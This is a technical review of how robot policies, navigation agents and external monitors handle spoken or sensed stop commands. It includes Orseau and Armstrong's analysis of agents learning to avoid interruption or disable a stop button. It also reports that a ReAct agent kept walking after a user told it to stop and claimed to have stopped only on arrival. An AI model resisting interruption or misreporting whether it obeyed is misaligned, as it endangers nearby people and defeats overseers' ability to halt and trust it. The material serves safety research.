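A separate control signal removes the need to teach the movement network what "stop" means. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a Fourier GR2 humanoid in which a vision-language model starts each answer with a special token. One token means the robot should only speak, another means it should act, and a third, HALT, ends the current action.

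The team made the training examples from existing recordings of robots at work. They inserted a remark such as "Stop!" at a random point and set the correct answer to the HALT token followed by "Okay, stopping." To vary the wording, they gave a model pictures of a robot at work and had it write interruptions and replies. This training raised the language model's accuracy on the stop commands in the team's test from 0% to 100%. It correctly identified finished tasks only 60% of the time.

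VITA-E runs two copies of the model, so that one can listen while the other works:

1. The active copy guides the arm through the task.
2. The standby copy receives whatever the person says.
3. If the standby copy answers with HALT, the software ends the active copy's loop of generating actions.
4. The software then sends the robot a final command to halt.

Code stops the arm, so the language model only has to recognise a request to stop, at any point in the task. The movement network needs no examples of staying still.

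The robot stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials. That is far better than any result in the "remain still" tests, but 30 trials are too few to establish the reliability a safety function needs. A system that failed one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30. The paper doesn't report how often the robot stopped when nobody wanted it to, or whether it kept hold of what it was carrying.

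It also doesn't report how long the robot took to stop. The only delay it measures is for spoken answers while the arm is working, which averaged 2.26 seconds over ten tests. The halt may come sooner, because HALT is the first token of the answer and the system can act on it without finishing a sentence. The model must still receive the speech and process it along with an image first.

The same mechanism switched tasks successfully in 28 of 30 trials. Before starting the new task, the robot reverses its recent movements until it is back in its starting pose. In the other two trials, the language model treated the new command as conversation and only replied to it, and it could do the same with a command to halt.

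### Models that listen while they move

*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ELLSA, a single model that combines hearing, speech and movement. It is "full-duplex", meaning it keeps listening while it speaks or acts. In each one-second block, ELLSA takes in a second of sound and current camera images, then produces either a few words or silence, along with a second of movement.

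The researchers trained ELLSA on ten interruptions, including "Stop now", "Do not move" and "Wait a second". The correct response is to say "Action Cancelled" and stop. In the test, a synthetic voice interrupted a simulated LIBERO task two to eight seconds after the instruction, and ELLSA responded correctly in 94.3% of episodes. The test also checked for false alarms, which few stop tests do, and ELLSA kept working in every episode in which the voice asked a general question or nobody spoke.

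The result is encouraging because the model recognized the command from audio and acted on it mid-task. But the test used the same ten phrases as the training, in new recordings of synthetic speech. The model missed about one stop command in 18, which is far too many for the command to be the main protection. The one-second blocks also add delay, because a word spoken early in a block can't affect the arm until the block ends. The model also treats "Wait a second" as a cancellation, although the speaker probably expects the robot to continue afterwards.

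More recent work on full-duplex robots is mostly about conversation. *Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026) describes ELLSA's successor, which generates speech, gestures and facial expressions. *Embodied Interaction Policy* (2026) shows an Astribot S1 robot that stops talking and listens when somebody interrupts it, but the movements involved are gestures. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) describes MIRA, another system on the same robot, whose experiments include interruptions. According to the survey, those experiments don't test whether the robot can check the state of its surroundings after an interruption and compensate for what it had already done.

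Halting an arm safely is much harder than falling silent when interrupted, because stopping an arm mid-movement can cause something to fall on someone. Pashangpour and colleagues demonstrated an interruptible robot that handles tools, but evaluated it with an audience questionnaire. People found its behaviour predictable and safe, but their answers don't measure how reliably it stops.

### Corrections in Hi Robot

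*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) splits control of the robot between two models. A high-level model uses images of the scene and the person's words to write a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A version of π0 turns that command into movement. The high-level model runs once a second, and immediately whenever the person speaks.

To train the policy, the researchers cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then used another model to generate what a person might have said to prompt each skill. The resulting examples include prohibitions and corrections made halfway through a task. When a person said "that's not trash" as the robot was clearing a table, the robot put the bowl back down. It could also respond to "leave it alone" and return to the earlier task once the person signalled that it could.

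π0 on its own did not react to live feedback. Adding the invented remarks to its training data helped less than adding the high-level model, and it often went back to clearing everything off the table. When a human expert typed the short commands instead, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly. So in these tests, the main difficulty was working out what to do next from the person's remarks.

Shi and colleagues didn't test whether their robot would halt on command. The high-level model can choose only among movements that π0 has learned, and the paper doesn't describe staying still as one of them. The bowl was different because putting an object down is an ordinary skill, so a robot built this way could handle an abort request better than a plain "stop". To add a halt, its designers could give the high-level model a HALT token like VITA-E's and have code hold the arm still when the model outputs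 it.

### Choosing between them, and starting again

| | SAFI | VITA-E | ELLSA | Hi Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | The forbidden task's instruction | A spoken request to stop | Ten spoken phrases | Any spoken or typed remark |
| Moments covered | The whole of each forbidden task | Random points in recorded tasks | Tested 2 to 8 seconds after the instruction | Any point, through short labelled skills |
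| What stops the arm | The policy's own output | Code outside the policy | The model's own output | Nothing specific to halting |
| Cost | About one point of success on permitted tasks | A second copy of the model | About 6% lower task success than its movement model alone | A second model |
| Resuming | Load the old checkpoint | Give a new command | Give a new command | Signal that the robot may continue |

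ELLSA's loss comes from combining speech and movement in one model, not from training it to stop. VITA-E's arrangement looks the most promising for a spoken halt, because training only has to link the word to a token, which is easy for a language model, and the movement network keeps its skills. SAFI is more useful for a known hazard that nobody may be watching for, because it doesn't need anyone to say "stop".

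A robot that responds to everything resembling "stop" will sometimes halt because of a television or a conversation across the room. These false stops matter less if the robot can resume easily. *HODAgent* (2026) shows a humanoid that cancels its walk when told to wait, confirms that it has stopped and sets off again on request. For an arm, repeating the original instruction should usually be enough, because the same tendency that makes policies hard to stop would help them resume. None of the experiments with VITA-E or ELLSA measured this.

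Some designs delay the interruption instead. *CIRRA* (2026) labels each skill of a Unitree G1 humanoid as interruptible immediately, at the next safe point or only at the end, because a badly timed interruption can make the robot drop what it is holding. Waiting makes sense when the new command is another errand, but it would be dangerous after "Stop!", which may mean that somebody's fingers are in the way. A halt command should therefore override the labels and keep the gripper closed.

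### When the robot learns from being interrupted

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error to collect more reward, so stopping it can change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem using the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot may learn that going outside brings little reward and stay indoors even on dry days. In other settings, a robot could learn to avoid the person or disable the stop button, if it can.

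Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't keep it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether this holds depends on the learning rule. Two classic rules estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)

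and Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action b available in the new state, whatever the robot does next, while Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot actually takes.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Suppose a robot reaches a state where carrying on has a value of 10 and holding still has a value of 2, γ is 0.9 and there is no immediate reward. If a person forces the robot to hold still, Q-learning still moves its estimate for the previous action towards 9, but Sarsa moves it towards 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns low values for states in which people tend to intervene. It becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one.

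The proof applies to a finite number of states and only if the robot keeps exploring all of them. Interruptions therefore can't be certain to succeed from the outset, though their probability of success may approach certainty over time. The interruption must also work by replacing the robot's action. If a person instead picks the robot up or deducts reward, Q-learning learns from those events as part of its experience. The result doesn't automatically extend to large neural networks, which only approximate Q.

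The theorem also assumes that the override works. It covers what a robot learns from being stopped, not whether the robot will obey a spoken "stop".

Policies that only copy demonstrations don't learn to avoid being stopped. Their training contains no reward that an interruption could reduce, and a deployed network doesn't change unless somebody trains it again. π0 ignores "remain still" because of what its training demonstrations contain, and there is no reason to suspect that it has learned to avoid interruption.

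The problem can return when developers retrain a policy on its own runs. ReSteer and *DERAIL* both let a policy practise switching tasks and then train it on its successes. Suppose a developer did this with ordinary work and counted a run as successful whenever the robot finished the task. The training data would then leave out runs in which the robot obeyed "stop" but include those in which it ignored the command and finished. Each round of training would favour ignoring the command, although nobody had set a reward for that. To prevent this, developers could cut each recording at the moment of the halt command, or count stopping as the correct result from that moment on.

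## Stopping robots that walk, roll and navigate

Policies that guide a robot through a building usually have a separate "stop" action, which the arm policies in the earlier sections lack. But this action means that the robot has arrived, and the usual tests check only whether the robot takes it at the right place. There are few direct tests of whether robots that navigate indoors halt when a person tells them to, and those tests are small. In one, a real humanoid halted and recovered a stable stance in nine of ten trials. A walking robot can also keep going after its software has accepted the command. In one simulated run, two humanoids carried their load almost half a metre further.

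### "Stop" as a sign of arrival

The standard task for these policies is Room-to-Room, in which a robot follows a written route description through a building it has never seen. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) collected 21,567 such descriptions for scans of 90 real buildings. One of them ends with "Wait by the moose antlers hanging on the wall." Their policy used the robot's current view to choose one of six actions: turn left, turn right, look up, look down, go forward or stop. Choosing "stop" ended the episode, which counted as a success if the robot was less than 3 m from the goal.

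A robot can fail this test by never finding the goal or by finding it and walking on. To separate the two, Anderson and colleagues also reported oracle success, which is the success rate the robot would have had if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal. With d_t for the distance to the goal after step t, and T for the last step, the two conditions are

success: d_T < 3 m

oracle success: the smallest of d_0, d_1, …, d_T < 3 m

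The difference between the two rates is the share of episodes in which the robot came within 3 m of the goal but finished farther away.

Most recent work uses a version called R2R-CE, in which the robot moves 0.25 m or turns 15° at a time instead of jumping between fixed viewpoints. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) presents a small navigation policy and lists published results for other policies. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models steer the simulated robot directly in 100 of the episodes. The table gives percentages of episodes, with the gap in percentage points.

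| System | Success | Oracle success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Room-to-Room policy, 2017 | 20.4 | 26.6 | 6.2 |
| People, 2017 | 86.4 | 90.2 | 3.8 |
| StreamVLN | 52.8 | 62.5 | 9.7 |
| AlphaNav | 53.3 | 62.2 | 8.9 |
| JOP-VLN | 69.9 | 76.4 | 6.5 |
| Efficient-VLN, larger version | 73.2 | 78.2 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, camera and basic moves only | 82.3 | 84.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with suggested waypoints and mapping tools | 88.0 | 91.7 | 3.7 |

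The gap has not shrunk much since 2017, but today's policies reach the area around the goal far more often. The original policy ended up too far from the goal in 23% of the episodes in which it had come close, compared with 6% for Efficient-VLN and 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with basic moves. These comparisons are rough because the versions of the task differ, but walking past the goal is no longer a large problem for the best systems.

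### Stopping too early

Oracle success does not capture the opposite mistake, stopping too early. A robot that stops 10 m short of the goal fails under both rules, so the episode adds nothing to the gap between success and oracle success. Karim and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake by replacing AlphaNav's own stop action with a perfect one that triggered within 1.5 m of the goal, leaving the rest of its navigation unchanged. Success for one trained version rose from 53.6% to 72.5%, more than twice the improvement that its oracle success of 62.2% would suggest. In 34.0% of episodes across three trained versions, the robot stopped without ever having made a decision within 3 m of the goal.

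Other systems have the same weakness. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) pools 1,800 trials from six benchmarks and attributes 45.8% of the failures to stopping early at a wrong target, on average 11 m from the goal. Zhou and colleagues sorted 44 failures that Claude Opus 5.5 made on route descriptions and attributed 15 to stopping in the wrong place. That count is approximate because a model helped with the sorting and nobody checked it independently.

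These figures measure how well a policy recognises its destination, and they are poor evidence of whether it would obey a person. AlphaNav is trained to stop wherever the robot is within 2 m of the goal. It also relies on images of what it has already passed. It normally keeps eight of these in memory, and when Karim and colleagues removed them all, it never stopped. This training gives little reason to expect the robot to halt when someone shouts "Stop!" in a corridor where nothing in view suggests it has arrived.

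A stop action still makes a spoken halt easier to build, because software that recognises the command can select that action directly. The software would also have to cancel movements already under way, since AlphaNav can drive a full metre before it looks again.

### "Do not go into the kitchen"

The standard score doesn't measure whether a robot obeys instructions about where not to go. Anderson and colleagues scored only the end point, because many of their instructions don't specify a path. A robot told to reach the bedroom without going through the kitchen would still count as successful if it got there by going through the kitchen.

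The closest to a direct test is the constrained navigation task in *UrbanGround* (2026), a benchmark set in a real-scale city. The agent must reach a stated destination while avoiding certain parts of the pedestrian area. But the task covers restrictions on where to walk in general, and these need not be worded with "not". The failures of robot arms on negated instructions don't settle the question either, because those policies had to choose between objects on a table, whereas a navigating robot often has a map on which software can mark a room as forbidden.

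*A Semantic Autonomy Framework for VLM-Integrated Indoor Mobile Robots* (2026) describes a design of this kind. The robot's map is a graph of places, and simple rules handle most instructions without a language model. Negation gets special treatment:

1. The software searches the original sentence for a negation or exclusion before doing anything else. In particular, it does so before it strips out common words, a step that could remove the "not".
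2. If it finds one, it skips the simple rules, so a remembered association between a phrase and a place can't override the prohibition.
3. It lists the forbidden places and gives the language model that list along with a notice that the instruction contains a negation.
4. It blocks the model's answer if the chosen place is forbidden, if it can't check the choice against the list, or if the model names no usable place.

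The last step makes the design promising, because the robot won't set off for a listed place even if the model fails to follow the notice. But the design depends on the first step, since a prohibition in words that the search doesn't recognise would go through the ordinary rules. The check also covers only the destination. To keep the robot from crossing the kitchen on its way elsewhere, the route planner would have to leave out the kitchen's part of the graph too.

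### Interrupting a robot on its way

Some tests that mention interruptions don't require the robot to stop. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, 2026) built 80,417 simulated episodes in which a more urgent errand arrives while the robot is working through a list. The robot must finish its current item, carry out the new errand and then return to the list. If it is walking to the refrigerator when the request comes, it should keep walking until it gets there. A high score on this test would not show that a robot stops on command.

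*HODAgent*, the humanoid system that can cancel a walk and resume it later, comes closer. In tests with spoken commands on a Unitree G1, the robot halted and recovered a stable stance in nine of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The robot passed only six of ten trials when a person corrected it during a movement and it had to adapt the rest of its plan. The developers also report that the robot's own microphone didn't always pick up what people said, which is a problem for any spoken stop command.

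In one recorded run, a user asked the robot to find a person dressed in black and wave. The robot had completed three forward moves of 0.5 m when that person said, "Stop approaching me!" One part of the system began to interpret the sentence while another continued the approach and, 1.46 seconds after the person spoke, started another move of 0.3 m. The stop took effect only then, and the robot did not walk any further or wave.

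The robot moved closer to someone who had just told it not to, because new movements could still start while the system was interpreting what the person had said. Software could hold back new movements whenever somebody speaks, then release them if the remark gives no reason to stop them. The robot would sometimes pause unnecessarily, but that seems a minor drawback when people are nearby.

In 15 of the same system's 164 simulated test cases, the user interrupts the robot on its way somewhere. The paper doesn't give a separate score for these cases, but it compares two agents in detail on one case, in which the user told the robot to stop and wait for permission to continue. *HODAgent* cancelled the walk. A simpler agent called ReAct, which used the same language model and received the same message, kept walking and confirmed that it had stopped only after it reached the destination.

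ReAct still passed the automatic check for task completion, because that check looked at the places the robot visited and its final report. ReAct failed only the separate assessment of how it had treated the user. A test of halting therefore has to record the robot's motion after the command, because the task score and the robot's own statement can both mislead.

None of these tests involved drones or wheelchairs. The correct response to a stop command differs for these machines too. A drone that stops its rotors falls, so it has to hover, which uses up the battery. A wheelchair can stand still safely but has to brake gently enough not to throw its user forward.

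### Momentum and balance

A wheeled robot that is wide and low enough stays upright whenever it brakes, but a two-legged robot can't simply freeze in the middle of a step. As it walks, its weight moves ahead of the foot it is standing on, and the next foot has to land in time to catch it.

A textbook model treats the walker as a single mass on a light leg, at a constant height h. To come to rest without another step, the robot has to put its foot ahead of the mass by

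x = v · √(h / g)

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 m/s, with the mass 0.7 m above the ground, x is about 13 cm. So a slow walker may need only one well-placed step to stop, but it does need that step. At twice the speed, the foot has to land twice as far ahead.

A real controller can take much longer. *CoEvolve* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two simulated G1 humanoids carrying a rigid half-kilogram load between them. To test how precisely the pair could stop, the researchers commanded a 25 cm move at 0.5 m/s, with no language model involved.

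The load had moved 19.3 cm when the software triggered the stop. It briefly reached 69.0 cm before coming to rest at 66.3 cm. It travelled 47.1 cm after the trigger, almost twice the length of the whole requested move. The front robot moved 47.7 cm in that time and the back one 48.3 cm.

Slow communication can't explain this. The software sent both robots the idle command within a millisecond, and they accepted it at most about 14 milliseconds later. At 0.5 m/s, a robot covers about 7 mm in that time, less than 2% of the extra distance. The load is also too light to have dragged two humanoids along.

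In the recording, the command stayed on "idle", but the controller's target poses kept moving forward, and so did the robots. The controller, SONIC, is the one that *HODAgent* uses on the real G1. One part of it plans the body's future poses ten times a second, and another follows them 50 times a second. At least some of the extra motion was therefore in the planned poses, so the robots' momentum alone doesn't explain it. The researchers couldn't identify the cause more precisely.

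This was a single simulated run with a humanoid sharing a load, so it doesn't establish a typical stopping distance for humanoids, especially those not sharing a load. It does show that a controller can accept a halt command almost instantly and still let the robot walk another half metre. If a log recorded only when the controller received the command, the robot would appear to have stopped almost immediately.

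The same problem arises with other robots. When Zhou and colleagues ran their models on a four-legged Unitree Go2, the software reported back the movements the model had requested, not how far the robot had actually moved. Such a report doesn't directly show whether the robot has halted.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Switching off a humanoid robot can make it fall, possibly onto the person who wanted it to stop. Its motors have to hold the knees against the weight of the body, and its controller constantly corrects small losses of balance. If the joints have no brakes, the legs give way when the power goes. Brakes that locked every joint would stop the knees from folding, but a robot locked in mid-step would still topple over.

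A safe stop for a walking robot therefore takes several stages. The robot first stops accepting new movements, then takes any step it needs to reach a balanced stance, and keeps balancing under power. Someone can switch it off once it is sitting, lying or hanging from a support. *HODAgent* follows the first part of this sequence. It counts a halt as successful only if the robot also recovers a stable stance, and after a gesture the robot must return to standing before it can walk again. The paper also warns that closing the connection to the robot doesn't guarantee that its controller has stopped, so unplugging the operator's computer does not replace a halt command.

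A quadruped can stop more easily than a humanoid because it can lower its body to the floor from a fairly stable position. A humanoid has further to fall and less room for error.

A powered stop needs a working controller, sensors and battery. If the controller fails, cutting the power may be the only way to end the motion, and a fall may then be the lesser harm. Engineers can reduce that harm with a support frame during tests, a clear area around the robot and joints that give way slowly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety includes control methods for handling hardware failures and falls, while research on adapting the main safety standards lags behind the technology.

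## Halting the robot from outside the policy, and how long it takes

A spoken "stop" is most likely to work if a separate program handles it instead of the policy. The program can detect the word, or danger in the scene, and signal the motor controller to stop the robot regardless of what the policy is doing. In the fastest published test of such a voice halt, a robot arm came to rest about a fifth of a second after the speaker finished the word, in all 20 trials. The halt no longer depends on the policy's response to the command, but the program can still miss the command, react to a word that meant something else, or react too late.

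### Listening for one word

A keyword detector is a small network that checks each short stretch of sound for one or a few fixed words. It runs constantly on the robot's own computer and can react as soon as the word ends. Full transcription turns everything a person says into text, which other software then searches for "stop". Transcription can handle any wording, but it usually has to wait until the speaker finishes. Many robots also send the sound to a remote server, which adds delay, according to *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition on robots.

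*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted arm whose user often can't push it away. An ordinary request starts with "Hey Rudi". A language model turns the request into a structured command, a set of rules checks it, and a small VLA moves the arm. A second detector listens continuously for "stop" and "pause", without a wake phrase, and signals the arm's controller directly, so it works even when the network is down or the language model is busy.

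The researchers said "stop" 20 times while the arm was approaching its target. The arm halted every time, with a median of 0.21 seconds from the end of the word to the last joint movement. Only lab members took part, and 20 trials are too few to reveal rare failures. The paper doesn't report how often the arm stopped when nobody wanted it to.

Stopping a robot through speech transcription has been slower. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, used an online transcription service with a UR3e arm. The word "STOP" bypasses the planning software and halts the arm until somebody says "OKAY" (engineers call this a latch). Stopping took 1.41 seconds on average, but the paper doesn't say how many stops were averaged. It describes the detection of "STOP" as reliable in all three trials. Three speakers each read out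 30 commands, only one of which was "Stop", so the overall accuracy of 97.9% reflects almost entirely how well the other commands were recognized.

In *OpenZilo*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in which ten lab members spoke Mandarin commands into a ring with built-in microphones. A transcription model on a local computer recognised "stop" in 49 of 50 trials, and a wheeled four-legged robot came to a standstill in 48. The median delay was 1.32 seconds from the end of the word, so transcription can take over a second even without a remote server.

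These systems ran on different robots, which could explain part of the gap. But *MARVIN* (Eirale, Martini and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap on a single home robot. Its keyword detector reacted to the robot's name in under 0.5 seconds, while the robot took 1.45 seconds to respond to a transcribed command.

A fast speech recogniser doesn't help if the command then waits for other software. In *VoicePilot* (2024), which describes a feeding robot, the user says "Hey Obi" and a language model then calls the stop function, so the most urgent command has to go through the slowest parts of the system. *Instructing Hierarchical Tasks to Robots by Verbal Commands* (Telkes, Angleraud and Pieters, 2023) put ordinary commands in a queue but gave "stop" its own high-priority channel, so it didn't have to wait for them.

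### Noise, distance and fear

A robot's motors can drown out a person's voice. Winiarski, Dudek and colleagues (2020), in *An intent-based approach for creating assistive robots' control systems*, worked with a TIAGo robot whose microphone sat next to the motor that turns its head. When the head moved, the rumble made speech almost impossible to recognise. They added an external microphone mounted on rubber bands and had five people say a keyword ten times from each of 12 places in a large room. It did better everywhere, but accuracy still dropped sharply behind tall cupboards and pillars. The team also added push buttons around the home.

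Other voices can also interfere. Eirale and colleagues gave their robot 20 commands in each of three settings. With a group of people talking in the background, the keyword detector picked up the robot's name 95% of the time, but the transcriber correctly recognised only 84% of the commands that followed. In a quiet room, both figures were 100%. Telkes and colleagues tested commands from one non-native English speaker in noise like that of a busy restaurant. "Stop robot" and "stop execution" were each recognised in all ten attempts, while "open tool" and "close tool" were each recognised in seven. Stop phrases may be relatively easy to recognise, but these samples are very small.

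The speakers in these tests were presumably calm. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025) tested recognisers on distant, emotional and shouted speech, and all of them struggled with shouting. One had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of 72% for fearful speech, compared with 58% for neutral speech. The speakers used the same phrases for every emotion, so the wording can't explain the difference. The test measured whole phrases, and a detector trained on shouts of "stop" might do much better. But a detector that passes tests on calm voices may still fail in an emergency.

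A frightened or injured person may also speak very quietly. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested 11 transcription systems on the same recordings, and some left out a large share of the whispered words that others caught. Often the cause was the software that runs before the recogniser and discards any sound it doesn't classify as speech. A robot's designers therefore have to test the whole path from the microphone to the motor. The same study found that every system made errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, so results for one group of speakers may not hold for another.

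None of the robot tests above includes results for people with impaired speech, although some people who most need an assistive arm have conditions that affect their speech. Xiao and Cossovich plan a study with wheelchair users.

### "Stop" without danger, and danger without "stop"

People often say "stop" to a robot when they don't want it to halt at once. *Making Sense of Stop* examined 132 uses of the word by people directing a small wheeled robot through a building from a distance. The participants believed the robot was autonomous, but two experimenters were controlling it.

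| When the person said "stop" | Uses | Example or typical purpose |
|---|---|---|
| As part of the original instruction | 38 | "Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall" |
| While clarifying the instruction | 9 | Correcting what the person had just said |
| While the robot was moving | 71 | Halting to look at something new, or to correct a mistake |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | The person hadn't noticed that it had already stopped |

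A keyword detector with a latch would react to all 132 cases. In the 38 where "stop" was part of the instruction, the robot would not move until somebody released the latch. Using the detector only to halt a moving robot would avoid most of these errors. When the robot is standing still, the sentence would go to the language software instead, and no movement would start until that software had finished. This rule would be hardest to apply in the gap between the robot accepting an instruction and starting to move, but nobody in the study said "stop" then.

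Leaving the decision to stop to a language model is riskier. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a language model controls how a robot moves while in contact with a person. Its instructions are to halt the robot only if the person explicitly says "stop", and to treat "stop here" as a request to adjust position. That is sensible in a calm session, but a person in pain could also shout "stop here". *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) describes a talking robot that classified what an interruption meant before responding. In three of its seven failures, it mistook an attempt to cut it off for agreement and kept talking.

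A "stop" meant for a child or a dog will also halt the arm. A detector could be trained to respond only to its owner's voice, but then a visitor who sees the danger first couldn't halt the arm, so responding to everyone is probably better.

People also object without saying "stop". Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot", which was actually an actor who made deliberate mistakes with most of them. Participants laughed, said "oh" or "ok", and repeated their instructions more loudly. One person saw a mistake coming and said, "No, not that one". A detector that reacts only to "stop" would have missed that warning. Adding "no", "wait" and "hey" would catch more warnings but also cause more false stops. Nobody was in danger, so the study doesn't show what people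 shout in an emergency.

The study also suggests a flaw in the latch that Sangchai and colleagues built. The word "OKAY" sets their robot arm moving again, but some people in the study said "ok" right after the supposed robot made a mistake.

### Programs that watch the scene

A person can't call out a warning about something they haven't noticed. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, present a system called TRIP that watches for people and for changes in the scene. It is designed for robots on which a general-purpose model, the agent, plans the work and runs a policy as one of its tools. Normally such an agent can't change its mind until the policy's run has ended, even if somebody has stepped in front of the arm. TRIP works as follows:

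1. The agent starts an action, such as running the policy, moving the arm directly or waiting. Along with it, the agent writes a short Python program called a tripwire.
2. While the action runs, the tripwire receives camera images, depth measurements and the robot's position. It can query a small vision-language model, for instance to locate a person in the image, and use the depth to work out how far away the person is.
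3. If nothing is wrong, the action continues. Otherwise the tripwire returns a reason, such as a person 0.6 m away and approaching.
4. The surrounding software halts the action at once, even in the middle of an action chunk, and holds the robot still. Only then does it call the agent.
5. The agent examines the scene, chooses what to do next and can rewrite the tripwire.

If o_t stands for what the robot observes at step t, m_t for the tripwire's memory and z_t for its verdict, a tripwire w is a function

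(m_{t+1}, z_t) = w(o_t, m_t)

The memory lets it compare distances over time and tell an approaching person from one standing still. If the program crashes or takes too long, the software also halts the robot, which is the right default for a safety check.

The researchers tested TRIP in 168 simulated kitchen scenes, where a moving human figure blocked the robot's path, moved objects or worked nearby. Any contact counted as a failure. The strongest policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, touched the person in roughly half of episodes when it ran alone. The table shows the results, in percent, when an agent supervised it. The contact figures cover the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve with nobody there.

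| Supervision | Episodes without contact | Tasks completed without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks only between actions | 61.3 | 31.0 |
| Agent writes and rewrites tripwires | 81.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent's first tripwire stays in place throughout | 61.3 | 33.3 |
| Fixed rule: hold while a person is within 0.6 m | 86.0 | 16.1 |

The tripwires halved the rate of contact, but only when the agent could rewrite them. The fixed rule was safest, mostly because the robot spent its time standing still. Contact still occurred in 14% of episodes under it, perhaps because a person can walk into a motionless robot.

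These rates are probably optimistic. The simulation paused while the models computed, so the person did not move during checks. On a real robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average, and somebody walking at 1 m/s covers 24 cm in that time. The tripwire processed about four images a second, so a hand that appears just after one image does not show up until the next, and the total delay can approach half a second.

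The tests on a real arm ran without pauses. The arm had to hang up a mug or a towel while one of the researchers blocked it or took the object away. With tripwires, it finished without touching the person in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 for the agent that looked only between actions and 1 of 40 for the policy alone. Some of the successes reflect better recovery from the disturbance as well as faster stopping.

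An agent's turn took 4.3 seconds on average. The tripwire halts the arm before calling the agent, so the arm stands still during that time. If the agent had to decide whether to halt, the arm would keep moving in the meantime.

### Adding up the delays

An arm that moves at speed v and starts to brake after a total delay t travels

d = v · t + d_brake

where d_brake is the braking distance. The usual example speed is 250 mm/s, a limit from industrial robot standards. At that speed, a delay of 0.24 seconds costs 6 cm and a delay of 4.3 seconds costs about 1.1 m, before braking.

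If an arm moving at speed v slows at a steady rate a, its braking distance is v²/2a. At a deceleration of 1 m/s², it stops in about 3 cm from 250 mm/s but needs 50 cm from 1 m/s. Real braking also depends on the load and how far the arm is extended. *An experimental evaluation of robot stopping approaches for improving fluency* (2024) describes a controller that works out an arm's stopping time and triggers the stop early enough to avoid a person.

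The first part of the delay is the time the person takes to react and speak. In a second test, Ding and colleagues started timing when a signal told the participant to stop the robot. The robot stood still 2.18 seconds later, compared with 1.32 seconds when they timed it from the end of the word "stop". So the participants took roughly 0.86 seconds to notice the signal and say the word. They were expecting the signal, so an unprepared person would probably take longer.

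The next table uses these measurements to compare a direct hold with a command that goes through the policy. The second column assumes the policy is OpenVLA-OFT, running its eight-action chunks at 20 actions per second and taking a tenth of a second to compute each one.

| Stage | Keyword detector and direct hold | Transcription and a new instruction to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and saying "stop" | 0.86 s | 0.86 s |
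| Recognising the word and braking | 0.21 s | 1.32 s |
| Finishing the current action chunk | none | up to 0.40 s |
| Computing the next chunk | none | 0.10 s |
| Total | 1.07 s | up to 2.68 s |
| Distance at 250 mm/s | 27 cm | up to 67 cm |

This is a rough estimate because the numbers come from different robots. The distances are slightly too high because a robot slows down as it brakes. The second column also assumes that the policy obeys, but policies rarely did in the tests of "remain still".

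The delay caused by chunking varies a lot. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies, which used chunks of 1 to 30 actions, by changing the scene while they ran. In the standard test, the robot kept any actions already queued when the scene changed. At 20 actions a second, a queue of 30 lasts 1.5 seconds, during which a robot moving at 250 mm/s travels 37 cm. Any program that halts the robot should therefore discard the queue.

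With a keyword detector, about four-fifths of the remaining delay is the person's reaction time. A faster recogniser would reduce the distance the arm travels before stopping by only a few centimetres, whereas halving the arm's speed would halve it. A program that monitors the scene also helps, because it can stop the arm before anyone reacts.

### Pressing a button

Ding and colleagues also let participants stop the robot by flicking the ring upwards. The robot stood still 1.24 seconds after the gesture began, almost a second sooner than with speech. Most of that gain came from faster recognition. People needed nearly as long to make the gesture as to say the word, but the robot stopped 0.49 seconds after the end of a gesture and 1.32 seconds after the end of a word. Gestures stopped the robot in 48 of 50 attempts, and speech in 47.

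A button needs no recognition, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly. *Athena* (2026) describes a radio-operated emergency stop for a rescue robot. Its developers switched it 1,000 times in each of five situations, including one through a building wall, and it worked reliably throughout. The radio delay was normally negligible compared with a person's reaction time, but in the worst case it was about as long.

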